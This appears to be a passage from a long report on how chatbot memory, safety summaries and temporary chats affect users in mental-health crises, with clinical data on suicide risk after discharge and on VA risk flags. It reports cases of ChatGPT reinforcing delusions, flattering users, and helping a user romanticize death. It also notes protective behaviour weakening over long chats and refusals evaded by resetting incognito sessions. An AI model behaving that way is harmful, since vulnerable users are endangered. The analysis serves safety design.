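Woodward's example of the first is a man with hundreds of photos of himself at a golf course. Gemini might conclude that he loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son. An assistant's view of someone's mood can be skewed in the same way. If a person opens the app mainly on bad nights and goes for a walk with a friend on good days, the record will consist almost entirely of bad nights, and even an accurate summary of it will describe the person wrongly.

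Venkatachary describes someone who buys heavy metal tickets for his brother's birthday and then gets recommendations for heavy metal concerts. Households that share an account cause similar confusion. A user who writes about suicide might be a mother asking how to talk to her suicidal son, or a novelist pasting in a chapter. The novelist can ignore a mistaken crisis banner, but a mistaken memory note can affect chats for months. Connected email can cause the same mistake, because an appointment confirmation from a clinic doesn't always make clear which family member is the patient.

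Outdated notes are the best-documented problem. Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. OpenAI acknowledged that its saved memories tended to go out of date, and Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT's Memory Works* (2026) quotes the company as saying they could also contradict one another. Corrections don't always help. In one of Venkatachary's examples, a user tells Gemini that he doesn't usually eat steak, and a week later it recommends a steakhouse.

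OpenAI's remedy for outdated notes is to have the background process rewrite them as time passes, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". This works for trips because they have end dates, but a depressive episode has no set end, and people who feel better seldom go back to tell the assistant. From the chats alone, a user who has recovered may look the same as one who has stopped confiding. The process can leave "user is having suicidal thoughts" in the present tense, which prolongs the extra care, or it can guess that the thoughts have stopped and put the note in the past tense, possibly while the user is still in danger.

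The available accuracy figures don't settle much of this. On OpenAI's own test of factual recall, the 2025 memory system scored 67.9% and the 2026 system 82.8%, according to *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory System with “Dreaming” Architecture to Cut Stale Context* (2026). In this kind of test, the model is asked something that requires a fact about the user and scored on whether it uses that fact correctly. The failure rate fell from about one in three to one in six.

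Good recall does not make a note accurate, however. A system that had wrongly recorded a user as depressed could score very well on recall by mentioning it whenever it was relevant, and better recall would make the false note more harmful. A test for mental health notes would need scripted chats in which the tester knows whose crisis it is and when it ends. The tester could then count the stored notes that name the wrong person, record one bad night as a diagnosis or still describe the crisis as ongoing after the user reports feeling better.

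### One sentence, three notes

Suppose a user writes on March 3, 2026, "I barely slept and can't see the point of anything." She might be severely depressed, or have a newborn or an exam in the morning. Six months later, she asks whether she should take a job with night shifts. The answer could depend on what the model wrote in its memory note in March.

| Note | What the model added or lost | Likely effect on the answer in September |
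|---|---|---|
| "User has depression and insomnia." | Adds two diagnoses; loses the date | Advises against the job on health grounds, perhaps with a crisis line |
| "User has trouble sleeping." | Turns one night into a pattern; loses the despair and the date | Warns that night shifts will make her sleep worse |
| "On March 3, 2026, user wrote that she had barely slept and couldn't see the point of anything." | Adds nothing; keeps the date | Discusses pay, hours and travel, perhaps asking how she sleeps now |

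The first note is the most obviously wrong, and a crisis line in an answer about shift work is odd enough that she may notice it and check the memory page. The second note is harder to catch because a sensible friend might also warn her about sleep and night shifts. She has no reason to suspect that the warning is based on one bad night in March.

The second note could also have been dangerous the next morning. If she had then asked for the maximum dose of a sleeping tablet, "trouble sleeping" would have made the question look more innocent than it would have with no note, because the model would have had a good explanation for the request and no sign of her despair.

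The third note is the best of the three for both questions, but anyone who opens the memory page on her unlocked phone can read her exact admission. The note also relies on the model to compare dates, and Venkatachary lists mixed-up timelines, such as treating a future deadline as past, among Gemini's known problems.

With no note, the assistant would answer her as it would a stranger. That is probably right in September, but it could have been wrong on the morning of March 4.

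### Reports after the April 2025 update

The real case closest to Ines's cover letter is that of Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer and city council member in Utah, which Futurism recounts from a 2026 Wall Street Journal report. While using ChatGPT to plan summer travel, he mentioned that he and his wife were divorcing. He told the Journal that over the following weeks and months, ChatGPT kept turning unrelated conversations back to his marriage. He objected, but it "wouldn't let go of it".

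ChatGPT had retained accurate information that he had supplied himself, but it used that information where it wasn't relevant. Google calls this problem "tunnel vision" in its own system. A British man living in the United States had a milder version of it when ChatGPT repeatedly recommended British-style pubs he didn't want to visit. These two anecdotes can't show how often this happens, but they do show that an accurate note can still be used where it isn't relevant.

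More serious accounts concern delusions. On April 10, 2025, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT could now refer to all of a user's past conversations. Micky Small, a screenwriter who had used ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half, told CBS News that she and many others she has met began to spiral "because of that memory change". A man whose wife came to believe she had found spiritual entities inside ChatGPT told Futurism that he had compared dates with another husband in the same position, and that both marriages had begun to deteriorate after the update. An entrepreneur who had grown up in an abusive religious community said that during his roughly six-month obsession, ChatGPT took on a religious tone and kept returning to painful moments from his youth.

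Memory is also an issue in lawsuits. The family of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who died by suicide, argue that GPT-4o used stored information to create "deeper intimacy". In his last conversation, according to the chat logs, ChatGPT referred to earlier conversations about his childhood while helping him romanticize death. The family say memory was one of several features that made the model dangerous, along with its flattery and humanlike manner.

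Memory could plausibly prolong a delusion by letting a new chat resume where the old one stopped. Without memory, a new chat would interrupt the delusion, because the model would no longer have the earlier conversation to agree with. GPT-4o behaved better in Moore and colleagues' replays, which left out memory. That fits this explanation, but the replays also differed from the original conversations in other ways.

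The timing can't settle the question, because later in April 2025 OpenAI also released a version of GPT-4o that it had to withdraw for being too flattering. A user who noticed ChatGPT change that month could have been reacting to either update or both. People who met because they had similar crises may also have arrived at a shared explanation by talking to one another. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT without such a crisis, and similar cases have involved Gemini, Meta AI and Character.AI, a companion chatbot.

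OpenAI could investigate this better than anyone outside the company. It released the June 2026 memory system first to paying users in the United States and planned to extend it to other countries over the following weeks. It could compare paying users in the United States with those elsewhere, before and after the release, by counting conversations with signs of delusion or suicidal intent, as it already does for its weekly estimates. A rise confined to users who had the new memory would be much stronger evidence than matching dates, although it would be weak evidence about the older system, which ran on a different model.

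## Safety notes, new chats and temporary chats: what carries over and what resets

Ordinary memory is an unreliable way to carry a warning between chats, because neither ChatGPT nor Claude is supposed to save health details by default. These defaults protect privacy, but when Ines asks about the medicine in a new chat on Monday, the model may have no record of what she wrote on Sunday.

OpenAI announced its solution, safety summaries, in May 2026, almost nine months after it had acknowledged the gap.

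### How safety summaries work

A safety summary is a short, factual note about something in an earlier chat that could matter in a rare, high-risk situation involving suicide, self-harm or harm to other people. OpenAI uses a model trained in safety reasoning to write these notes, and ChatGPT is supposed to use one only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes "only for a limited time" but does not say how long.

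Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much of the earlier context matters and how long ChatGPT should take it into account. OpenAI has not published their recommendations.

Three steps would have to work for a safety note to protect Ines. On Sunday, the safety model would have to treat her sentence about not waking up as serious enough for a note, which isn't certain because she described a wish rather than a plan. On Monday, the system would have to connect her one-line question about a medicine with that note. ChatGPT would then have to act on the connection, perhaps by withholding the figure and asking how she has been since the night before. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all three would work about 73% of the time.

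### What the results show

OpenAI reported how much safe responses improved on its own tests, which it designed to be difficult, but not the rates before or after. It also didn't specify whether "improved by 50%" means a relative rise, such as from 40% to 60%, or a rise of 50 percentage points. Because the new rate can't exceed 100%, the old rate was at most about 67% if the rise was relative, or 50% if it was in percentage points.

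| Test | Reported improvement | Highest possible earlier rate (relative rise) | Highest possible earlier rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long single chat, suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Long single chat, harm to others | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Across chats, suicide and self-harm (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 72% | 61% |
| Across chats, harm to others (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% | 66% | 48% |

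So before the change, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least 28% of the self-harm tests that spanned several chats. How often it fails now is unknown, because a relative rise of 39% could have taken the rate of intended responses from 70% to 97%, or from 30% to 42%.

The results also don't isolate the effect of the notes. OpenAI updated its policies and its training at the same time, and those changes probably account for most of the gain in single chats, where the model already has the earlier messages. For the tests across chats, OpenAI doesn't say whether a note was always available or the system had to write and find one. If the notes were always available, the tests skipped writing and finding them, which are two of the three steps that Ines depends on.

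The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations, which suggests that the model is better at choosing relevant information than at stating it correctly. On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that most notes contained a small error, or that about five in six were perfect and the rest scored 1. The difference matters because a highly relevant note can be seriously wrong, for example if it turns "would rather not wake up" into "plans to overdose".

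OpenAI checked whether the notes made everyday chats worse and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This is reassuring for ordinary requests, such as cover letters and recipes, but it is weak evidence about people with an innocent reason to ask about dangerous things, who are the most likely to suffer from a mistaken note. For example, a nurse who once wrote about a terrible night shift may ask about doses every day, and her experience would barely affect an average across ordinary users.

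OpenAI has not published how often the safety model writes a note about someone who was never at risk. If the model did this for one in a thousand of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, a million people would have a mistaken note. Most would never notice, because the note should stay unused until they ask something that seems related.

### What users can see and change

Neither the May post nor OpenAI's later documentation explains whether users can read, correct or delete a safety summary. According to OpenAI's help page on memory, ChatGPT can still use limited context for safety in rare, high-risk situations when memory is off. The page's list of places to check when removing a piece of information does not include safety summaries.

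OpenAI has a different process for people it suspects of planning violence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, including patterns of behavior over time. A ban can extend to a user's other accounts, but the user learns of it and can appeal. A mistaken safety summary harms a user much less than a ban does, but she may never learn of the mistake.

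There are reasons to prevent users from seeing or deleting the notes. Reading "user expressed a wish to die" on a settings page could hurt someone who is already struggling, and a person who is planning suicide could delete the note before asking for a dose. Neither reason justifies keeping the expiry period secret, because OpenAI could publish it without revealing anyone's note.

### Temporary and incognito chats

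When OpenAI introduced memory, it recommended temporary chats to anyone who wanted a conversation without memory. Users now choose before the first message whether to personalize a temporary chat, which lets it use existing memories and custom instructions. Either way, the chat creates no new memories unless the user later saves it, which turns it into a regular chat.

Safety context is an exception to both settings. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may still use information from earlier conversations for limited safety purposes, and refers readers to the May post for details. If Ines opened an unpersonalized temporary chat on Monday, ChatGPT could still use what she wrote on Sunday for those purposes, although the word "unpersonalized" probably suggests otherwise.

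The help page is less clear about the reverse case, in which the user makes the disclosure in a temporary chat and asks the dangerous question in a regular one. OpenAI can keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days as a safety measure, so it could write a safety summary from one, but it hasn't said whether it does.

Anthropic described Claude's incognito chat as a "clean slate" when it introduced the feature in 2025. The chat doesn't involve memory, and Claude can't find it in later searches of past conversations. The user can't reopen it or convert it to a regular chat, although Anthropic keeps a copy for 30 days by default. Switching memory off for a single chat isolates it less, because the chat stays in the user's history and Claude can still find it from other chats.

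Anthropic's help pages on memory and incognito chats don't describe anything like a safety summary, but the company keeps some records for other purposes. If its classifiers flag a conversation, Anthropic may use it to improve its internal safety models and enforce its policies. The privacy company DeleteMe reports that Anthropic can keep flagged messages for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. These records concern possible violations of Anthropic's usage policy, and a score used only for enforcement would not make Claude more careful with Ines on Monday.

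Google keeps Gemini's temporary chats for up to 72 hours to write replies and process any feedback, and does not use them to personalize later chats.

Meta went furthest when it launched Incognito Chat for its assistant on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app on May 13, 2026, one day before OpenAI announced safety summaries. In *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*, Meta promises that nobody, including Meta, can read these conversations. The messages disappear when the session ends, and according to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, closing the app or locking the phone ends it.

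Protection still works inside a session. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the assistant would steer users toward helpful information, then refuse, and eventually stop interacting with them (Chan (2026), in *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*). But a user who gets a refusal can lock her phone, unlock it and ask again, and the assistant will have no record of the first attempt. She may also reset the chat by accident, since people often lock their phones.

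### What each reset leaves behind

The table shows what happens to any weakening of the model's protective behavior during the conversation, to what the model knows about the user's danger, and to the company's stored labels and safety notes.

| Action | Erosion | Knowledge of danger | Stored labels and safety notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chat | Ends | Conversation gone; memory notes remain | Remain; ChatGPT may use a safety summary |
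| Temporary or incognito chat | Ends | Conversation gone; memory notes unavailable, except in ChatGPT's personalized version | Remain; ChatGPT may use a safety summary |
| Compaction | May continue | Depends on what the summary keeps | No documented effect |
| Deleting a chat | Ends, because the user has to start another | Conversation gone; separate memory notes can remain | Not documented for safety summaries; Anthropic may keep flagged chats |
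| Clearing memory | Continues in the open chat | Notes gone; old chats remain | ChatGPT may still use a safety summary |
| Model update | May shrink or grow | Conversation and notes remain | No documented effect |

Clearing memory has different effects in different products. In Claude, pausing memory keeps the existing notes for later, including any on sensitive topics, while resetting it permanently deletes them all. ChatGPT users who have the "Reference chat history" setting can switch it off, and OpenAI then schedules what it had derived from old chats for deletion within 30 days. Gemini users can delete the last hour or day of activity in one step, which would suit someone who regrets one night's chats. If they switch off Gemini's activity record altogether, Google also disconnects Gmail, Maps and other services.

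A model update is the only event in the table that users don't choose, and it can strengthen or weaken protection. On its standard self-harm test, OpenAI reported scores of 83.6% for GPT-5.1 Instant, 93.6% for GPT-5.2 Instant, 88.4% for GPT-5.3 Instant and 87.8% for GPT-5.5 Instant. The last drop is not statistically significant. Scores on OpenAI's mental health test rose sharply between two versions of GPT-5 in 2025, then fell slightly with GPT-5.1 Instant.

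If an update replaces the model partway through a long chat, the new model has to continue from the old model's replies. Anthropic's prefilling tests suggest that a good enough model can recover if those replies were unsafe. A worse one might follow their example, or behave less safely than the old model did.

### Why a new chat both helps and harms

The central difficulty, shown in the first two rows of the table, is that a new chat removes the sentence that gave the assistant a reason to be careful, along with everything that weakened its protective behavior, including two hundred turns of relaxed talk and its own easygoing replies.

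Which effect matters more depends on what the user writes next. If Ines opens a new chat and writes that she wants to die, she is probably better off than in the old one, because models respond very well to a single message with a clear risk. If she asks about the medicine instead, she is worse off, because the new chat contains no sign of risk.

A new chat without memory would have helped Allan Brooks with almost no downside, because very little in the long conversation protected him. "Start a new chat" is good advice for someone whose beliefs the chatbot has been reinforcing, but it is risky when the person's earlier messages are the only warning sign.

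A developer can separate the two effects by carrying over the fact without the conversation, and safety summaries do roughly that. A note that on Sunday night the user expressed a wish to die takes up little of the context window and doesn't bring back the assistant's relaxed tone. Chen's experiment, in which restoring one rule brought back an agent's compliance, offers some support for the idea. But ChatGPT would still have to work out how a note about Sunday applies to a question asked on Monday.

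A short note also loses detail that could matter. It might record Ines's disclosure but omit that talking about her sister calmed her down, or that she had promised to call her sister. Without the whole chat, the assistant couldn't ask whether she made the call, and would be more likely to respond to her as it would to anyone at risk.

### Whether users should have a full reset

A full reset would return the assistant to its default behavior, with no memory notes, safety summaries or other traces of earlier chats affecting its replies. Meta's Incognito Chat comes close. ChatGPT doesn't offer a full reset, because it keeps using context from earlier chats for safety.

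Cathcart defended Incognito Chat's privacy by arguing that people ask AI systems meaningful questions about their lives and shouldn't always have to share the details with the companies. People may also say more about their distress if they trust that it won't carry over to later chats. But a company can keep chats private from its own staff without removing all continuity between them. For example, a safety note could stay on the user's phone, where the assistant could read it but the company could not.

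Mistakes are a stronger reason. The novelist whose chapter ChatGPT misread as a confession and the mother who asked about her son both need a way to undo the error. A correction button would fix it without losing as much else as a full reset, but only if users could see the note. A person in danger could also press the button, so OpenAI might have someone review corrections, as it does with appeals against bans. For now users can neither correct nor reset the notes, so the novelist can only wait an unknown length of time.

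The main argument against a full reset is that the person most motivated to use one may be the person in the most danger. If clearing the record takes one tap, a user who wants a dose will clear it. But she can already open a different assistant or a search engine, so the note stops only people who aren't trying to get around it. That still covers many people. Ines opened a new chat on Monday because that is how people ask a new question, not to escape the warning. Her case supports carrying the warning over by default, but it has little bearing on whether someone should be able to refuse it deliberately.

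Starting again with a new account may also reduce protection. Common Sense Media testers posing as teenagers got no parental alerts on their new accounts, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think* reports that alerts came only on much older accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The system may consider an account's history, or, as OpenAI suggested, the parental controls on the new accounts may not have finished activating. Either way, a teenager with a new account had less protection for a while.

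A full reset would also disadvantage other users, because an assistant that cannot know who is at risk has to give everyone the same answer. In a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, Cathcart said that Incognito Chat would err on the side of caution by refusing requests that could be interpreted as harmful. A parent with a feverish child may then get a refusal because the assistant can't tell her apart from Ines. With a safety summary, ChatGPT can in principle answer the parent and be careful with Ines, but only if the notes are accurate.

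The same report raises the problem that if a chat contributed to a suicide and nobody can recover it, the family would have no way to show its role. The Raines' lawsuit relies on their son's chat logs, and Adler could analyze Brooks's case only because Brooks still had the transcripts. A company could address this by keeping a sealed copy that the assistant never reads, as Anthropic in effect does for 30 days. Thirty days may be too short for a grieving family to learn that the chats existed, and Gemini's 72 hours almost certainly is.

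Some protection can survive a reset without any hidden record if the user sets it up in advance, as with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify her contact, and the alert contains no transcript, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk*. But the feature would not help with Monday's question on its own, because that chat contains nothing for the systems to detect.

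Carrying a safety summary into the next chat by default seems right, since most people who open a new chat are not making a decision about their safety. The case for letting users refuse it depends heavily on how long it lasts. Someone who dislikes the summary can wait if it expires after a few days, but needs a way to remove it if it lasts a year. OpenAI has not said how long these summaries last.

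## How long suicide risk stays raised after a crisis

Clinical research offers a starting point for deciding how long a safety note should last. Researchers can measure how suicide risk changes from the first days after discharge to many years later by using hospital discharge dates and death registers, which a chat assistant does not have.

### After a psychiatric hospital stay

Researchers usually report suicides per 100,000 person-years, which is the number they would expect if they followed 100,000 people for one year each. This unit lets them compare periods of different lengths, such as a week and a decade. The number of deaths per 100,000 patients in a single week is about 1/52 of that week's rate.

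*Suicide Rates After Discharge From Psychiatric Facilities* (Chung, Ryan and colleagues, 2017) combined 100 studies and found a rate of 1,132 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first three months after discharge, about 100 times the global rate. The rate was 494 in studies that followed patients for one to five years and 277 in those that followed them for more than ten, according to Psychiatric News' *All Patients at Risk for Suicide After Psychiatric Facility Discharge, Study Finds* (2017). Both averages include the high-risk first months, so the rate in the tenth year alone is probably below 277.

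At an annual rate of 1,132 per 100,000, a patient has about a 0.28% chance of dying by suicide within three months, or about one in 350. More than 99% of patients can therefore survive the period even when their risk is a hundred times the normal one.

*Meta-analysis of suicide rates in the first week and the first month* (Chung, Hadzi-Pavlovic and colleagues, 2019) found rates of 2,950 suicides per 100,000 person-years in the first week after discharge and 2,060 in the first month. The true rates are probably lower, because studies with high rates were more likely to be published. Rates also vary widely between groups of patients. NEJM Journal Watch summarizes a study of 770,643 patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, after a first psychiatric stay of up to 30 days. Their rate in the first three months was 178 per 100,000 person-years, or about one suicide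 per 2,250 patients over that period.

Aaltonen, Sund and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed timing in *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression*. They followed Finnish adults after 193,197 hospital stays for depression and counted 1,976 suicides. Each follow-up lasted up to two years or until readmission. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their rates and counts.

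| Time since leaving hospital | Suicides per 100,000 person-years | One patient's chance during that period | Share of the two-year suicides by its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0–3 | 6,062 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% |
| Days 4–7 | 3,884 | 1 in 2,350 | 9% |
| Days 8–30 | 2,474 | 1 in 640 | 23% |
| Days 31–90 | 1,545 | 1 in 390 | 42% |
| Days 91–365 | 758 | 1 in 175 | 76% |
| Second year | 478 | 1 in 210 | 100% |

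The suicide rate in the first three days was nearly 13 times the rate in the second year. But more than half of the suicides happened after the first three months, because the later periods are much longer. Extra care that lasted only a week would have ended before 91% of the suicides. Wolters Kluwer (2019) reports a similar pattern from a review of 48 studies, in which 26% of suicidal acts came within a month of discharge, over 40% within three months and 73% within a year.

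The rate in the second year was still roughly 25 times that of the general population. The risk therefore has no obvious end date, and a developer who wanted an assistant's protective behavior to end at some point would have to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

Aaltonen and colleagues also found that different warning signs matter at different times. Severe symptoms at admission mattered most in the first days, and their effect had largely disappeared after a year. A suicide attempt in the previous four years roughly doubled the risk throughout. Living alone was not a warning sign at first but became one later. A note about someone's current state may therefore go out of date much sooner than a note about their history.

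*Suicide after involuntary psychiatric care* (Grossmann, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) found that Swedish patients treated against their will had a suicide rate of 2,941 in the first month, almost the same as psychiatric inpatients in general. Over five years, their rate was 57% higher than that of inpatients in general and about 55 times that of the general population. Even in this group, most patients did not die by suicide during follow-up (2.9% did, over a median of 4.4 years).

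Part of the early fall in risk is due to when studies start measuring it. Hospitals admit people at their worst, and Grossmann and colleagues point out that someone at an extreme is likely to be less extreme at the next measurement, with or without treatment. The review *Suicide Risk Following Psychiatric Hospitalization* suggests that the high rates reflect how ill these patients are as well as the effect of the hospital stay.

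Suicide risk is still exceptionally high in the first days after discharge. In England and Wales, *Early Post-Discharge Suicide in Mental Health Patients* counted 826 suicides in the first week after discharge over 20 years, 428 of them within three days. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 Swedes who died by suicide within three months of leaving hospital. Half of them died more than 32 days after discharge. Doctors' notes of suicidal thoughts, plans or raised risk did not predict who died sooner, which fits the generally poor accuracy of suicide predictions for individuals.

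### After self-harm

Ines has not been in a psychiatric hospital. People who go to an emergency department after harming themselves are a somewhat closer comparison, although she has not done that either.

The review *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm* (2002) combined 90 studies. In the typical study, 16% of patients harmed themselves again within a year without dying, and 2% died by suicide in that year. After more than nine years, around 7% had died by suicide. Carroll, Metcalfe and Gunnell (2014), in *Hospital Presenting Self-Harm and Risk of Fatal and Non-Fatal Repetition*, estimated that 1.6% died by suicide in the first year. The risk of suicide is therefore much higher in the first year than in a later one, but most of the suicides happen after the first year.

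*Meta-analysis of suicide rates among people discharged from non-psychiatric settings*, by Wang, Swaraj and colleagues, found a suicide rate of 483 per 100,000 person-years among people who left emergency departments or general wards after suicidal thoughts or behavior. This broader group includes patients who had suicidal thoughts but had not harmed themselves. The rate is close to that of psychiatric patients followed for one to five years. Average follow-up was also about five years, so the rate was probably higher soon after discharge.

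None of these studies include people who mention suicidal thoughts only to a chat assistant. Some of these people are in as much danger as the patients studied, while others have had the same thought for years without acting on it.

### Thoughts that change within hours

Suicide rates show how risk changes over months, but not how one person's thoughts change during an evening. To study that, researchers send short questions to people's phones several times a day.

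In *Examination of Real-Time Fluctuations in Suicidal Ideation and Its Risk Factors*, Kleiman, Turner and colleagues (2017) collected ratings of suicidal thoughts a few hours apart from 54 adults who had attempted suicide in the past year and 36 psychiatric inpatients. More than a quarter of the ratings differed from the previous one by at least a standard deviation, a large change for these participants, and nearly everyone had at least one such change. Hopelessness and loneliness also rose and fell within hours, but they were weak predictors of the next change in suicidal thoughts.

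*Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) followed 105 adults with recent suicidal thoughts for 42 days, sometimes questioning them every ten minutes for an hour. Periods of intense suicidal thinking lasted one to three hours on average. The desire to die lasted longer than the intent to act. A person's current intent helped predict their intent for the next two to three hours, while their current desire helped predict their desire for about 20 hours.

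How long severe suicidal desire seemed to last depended on how often people were asked about it. The estimate was 9.5 hours when questions were hours apart, but 1.4 hours when they were ten minutes apart. An assistant has an even less complete record, because it learns about a user's state only when the user writes.

These findings are compatible with a risk that lasts for months, because short, intense episodes can keep returning, with calmer hours or days between them. The suicide rate for a month depends on how often the episodes come and how dangerous each one is.

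As a simplified example, suppose a patient has the average suicide rate for the first three months after discharge, 1,132 per 100,000 person-years, and all of her risk falls within one two-hour episode each day. Her chance of suicide on any given day is about 1 in 32,000, but her hourly risk during the episode is 12 times the day's average. Real risk is not confined so neatly, and the phone studies measured suicidal thoughts, so it is an inference that deaths concentrate in the same hours.

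This affects how an assistant should interpret reassurance. If Ines writes at 11 p.m. that she would rather not wake up and at midnight that she is fine, both messages may be true. The second may mean that the episode has ended, but it is weak evidence that there won't be another in the next few days.

### Contact after a crisis

Follow-up care could help by preparing a person for the next episode or by staying in touch through the months when episodes may return. *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care* (Stanley, Brown and colleagues, 2018) tested a combination of the two. Each patient worked with a clinician to write a safety plan, a short list of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact, sources of professional help and ways to make their surroundings safer. Staff then phoned the patient at least twice, starting within 72 hours.

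Five emergency departments for American veterans used the plan and the calls, and four gave their usual care. Over six months, suicidal behavior, mostly nonfatal, occurred in 3.0% of the 1,186 patients given the plan and calls and 5.3% of the 454 given usual care. Patients given the plan and calls also had about twice the odds of attending outpatient mental health care.

The researchers did not assign patients at random, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Only 60 patients in total had suicidal behavior. The design also can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls, which matters for an assistant that could help write a plan but would not normally phone anyone.

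In a Korean cohort, *Follow-Up Timing After Discharge and Suicide Risk* found an 18% lower suicide risk among patients who saw a doctor within seven days than among those who had no follow-up visit. This evidence has a similar weakness, since patients who keep an early appointment may already be safer, and a patient who dies on the second day cannot attend an appointment on the sixth. The suicide rate is highest in the first week after discharge, but only about half of American psychiatric inpatients received any outpatient care in that week, according to an expert quoted by Psychiatric News.

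An older trial provides stronger evidence for caring letters. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention*, Motto and Bostrom (2001) studied 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or suicidal thoughts and had then refused continuing treatment. They randomly assigned about half to receive short letters for five years, monthly at first and later every three months. The letters expressed concern and asked for nothing in return.

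The group that received letters had a lower suicide rate in each of the five years, and the difference was statistically significant over the first two. The gap then narrowed and was gone by year 14. The benefit was clearest when the letters were most frequent and the patients' risk was probably highest, although the trial can't show which of these mattered.

Later trials have not clearly reproduced the result. Beautrais, Gibb and colleagues (2010), in *Postcard Intervention for Repeat Self-Harm*, sent six postcards over a year to patients in New Zealand who had harmed themselves. Once they accounted for earlier self-harm, the postcards made no significant difference to how many patients came back or how often.

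In *Effect of Augmenting Standard Care for Military Personnel With Brief Caring Text Messages*, Comtois, Kerbrat and colleagues (2019) sent texts for a year to about half of more than 650 American service members. The texts did not significantly affect the main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and incidents that led to hospital admission or evacuation. Fewer recipients reported a suicide attempt (9% against 15%), but that was a secondary result. Both trials were too small to detect a change in suicide deaths, the outcome in the letter trial, so they weaken the case for brief contact but don't disprove it.

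### What applies to a chat assistant

The rates themselves do not apply to ChatGPT users. The Finnish study covered 91,161 people over 22 years, all ill enough to be admitted to a hospital. By OpenAI's estimate, more than ten times as many people may show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT in a single week. Most of them have probably never been in a psychiatric hospital, and no clinician has confirmed the signs the classifier detected.

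False alarms would lower the average risk further. In the earlier illustration, about nine in ten of a classifier's alarms were false. Even if every correctly flagged user had a discharged patient's three-month risk of one in 350, the average across everyone flagged would be about one in 3,500, plus a small amount from the users flagged by mistake.

A patient leaves hospital after a period of treatment, while a user may write to an assistant at the worst moment of an untreated crisis. The user's first hours after writing could therefore be more dangerous than a patient's first hours at home. They could also be much less dangerous if the message was a passing remark, and the assistant may not be able to tell which from the text alone.

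The general shape of the risk, a steep fall followed by a long tail, is more likely to apply to people who disclose suicidal thoughts in a chat, since it would be surprising if they were in equal danger the next day and a year later. This supports being most careful in the first days and less so afterward, but it doesn't show how many days the extra care should last.

How strongly the assistant responds matters as well as for how long. If Ines had been one of the Finnish patients, her week-ten cover letter would have fallen in days 31 to 90, when the suicide rate was still more than 80 times that of the general population. But her chance of suicide on that day would have been about 1 in 24,000. It would be reasonable for the assistant to stay alert to new warning signs, but putting a crisis line under the cover letter would do almost nothing for her safety.

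An assistant has an advantage over a clinic because it is available at any hour. *The Association Between Sleep Disturbance and Suicidality in Psychiatric Inpatients*, the plan for a phone study, notes that risk rises further when patients lie awake at night, when clinics and friends are hardest to reach. If intense episodes last a few hours, a calm conversation at two in the morning could help someone get through one. The phone studies make this plausible but did not test it.

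The follow-up trials support contact that requires little from the patient, but people sent the letters and made the calls. A patient who received a letter knew that a person had thought of her. An automatic message might feel different, especially if it arrived every time she opened the app. The safety plan may be easier to adapt for an AI assistant, because the patient helps write it, keeps it and can change it. She can't do this with a hidden safety summary, although it could still protect her if she forgot the plan.

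## Time-limited risk flags in health records

A hospital that learns of a patient's suicide attempt has to decide how long the attempt should affect the way staff treat them. Since 2008, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans, has flagged some patients' electronic records for high suicide risk. Staff have to review each flag at least every 90 days. The flag prompts later readers of the record to take extra care, much as OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to do in later chats.

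### One patient, from flag to removal

VA staff may place a flag of any kind only if colleagues need the information at first contact with the patient and the risk outweighs the loss of privacy, according to *Managing Risk and Care* (2025), a Military.com article on the department's 2023 rules (Directive 1166). That loss is considerable because the flag appears at every VA facility the patient visits, and anyone who opens the record sees it, including a nurse treating a sprained ankle. Hospitals ran their own versions of the suicide flag until the VA replaced them with a national one in 2013, according to the revision history in the Department of Veterans Affairs' *Patient Record Flag (PRF) User Guide* (2019).

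Suppose Owen, a 38-year-old veteran, takes an overdose and survives. His doctor refers him to the hospital's suicide prevention coordinator, who decides whether to activate the flag. *Suicide Mortality Among Veterans Health Administration Care Recipients* lists the usual grounds as a verified report of a suicide attempt, serious current suicidal thoughts, or warning signs such as threats of self-harm. Because Owen's overdose qualifies, the coordinator activates the flag, records the reason, and contacts his primary care doctor and psychiatrist so that they can check his treatment plan against his current risk.

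The flag helps Owen only if it leads to care, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tracks that care against deadlines. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* lists what the VA measured at 141 medical centers in 2019. Owen should have a safety plan within seven days, at least four mental health visits in the first 30 days, at least one visit in each of the next two months, and a case review between days 80 and 100. Software the VA released in 2013 lists flagged patients' appointments each day, and if Owen misses one, staff must try to reach him.

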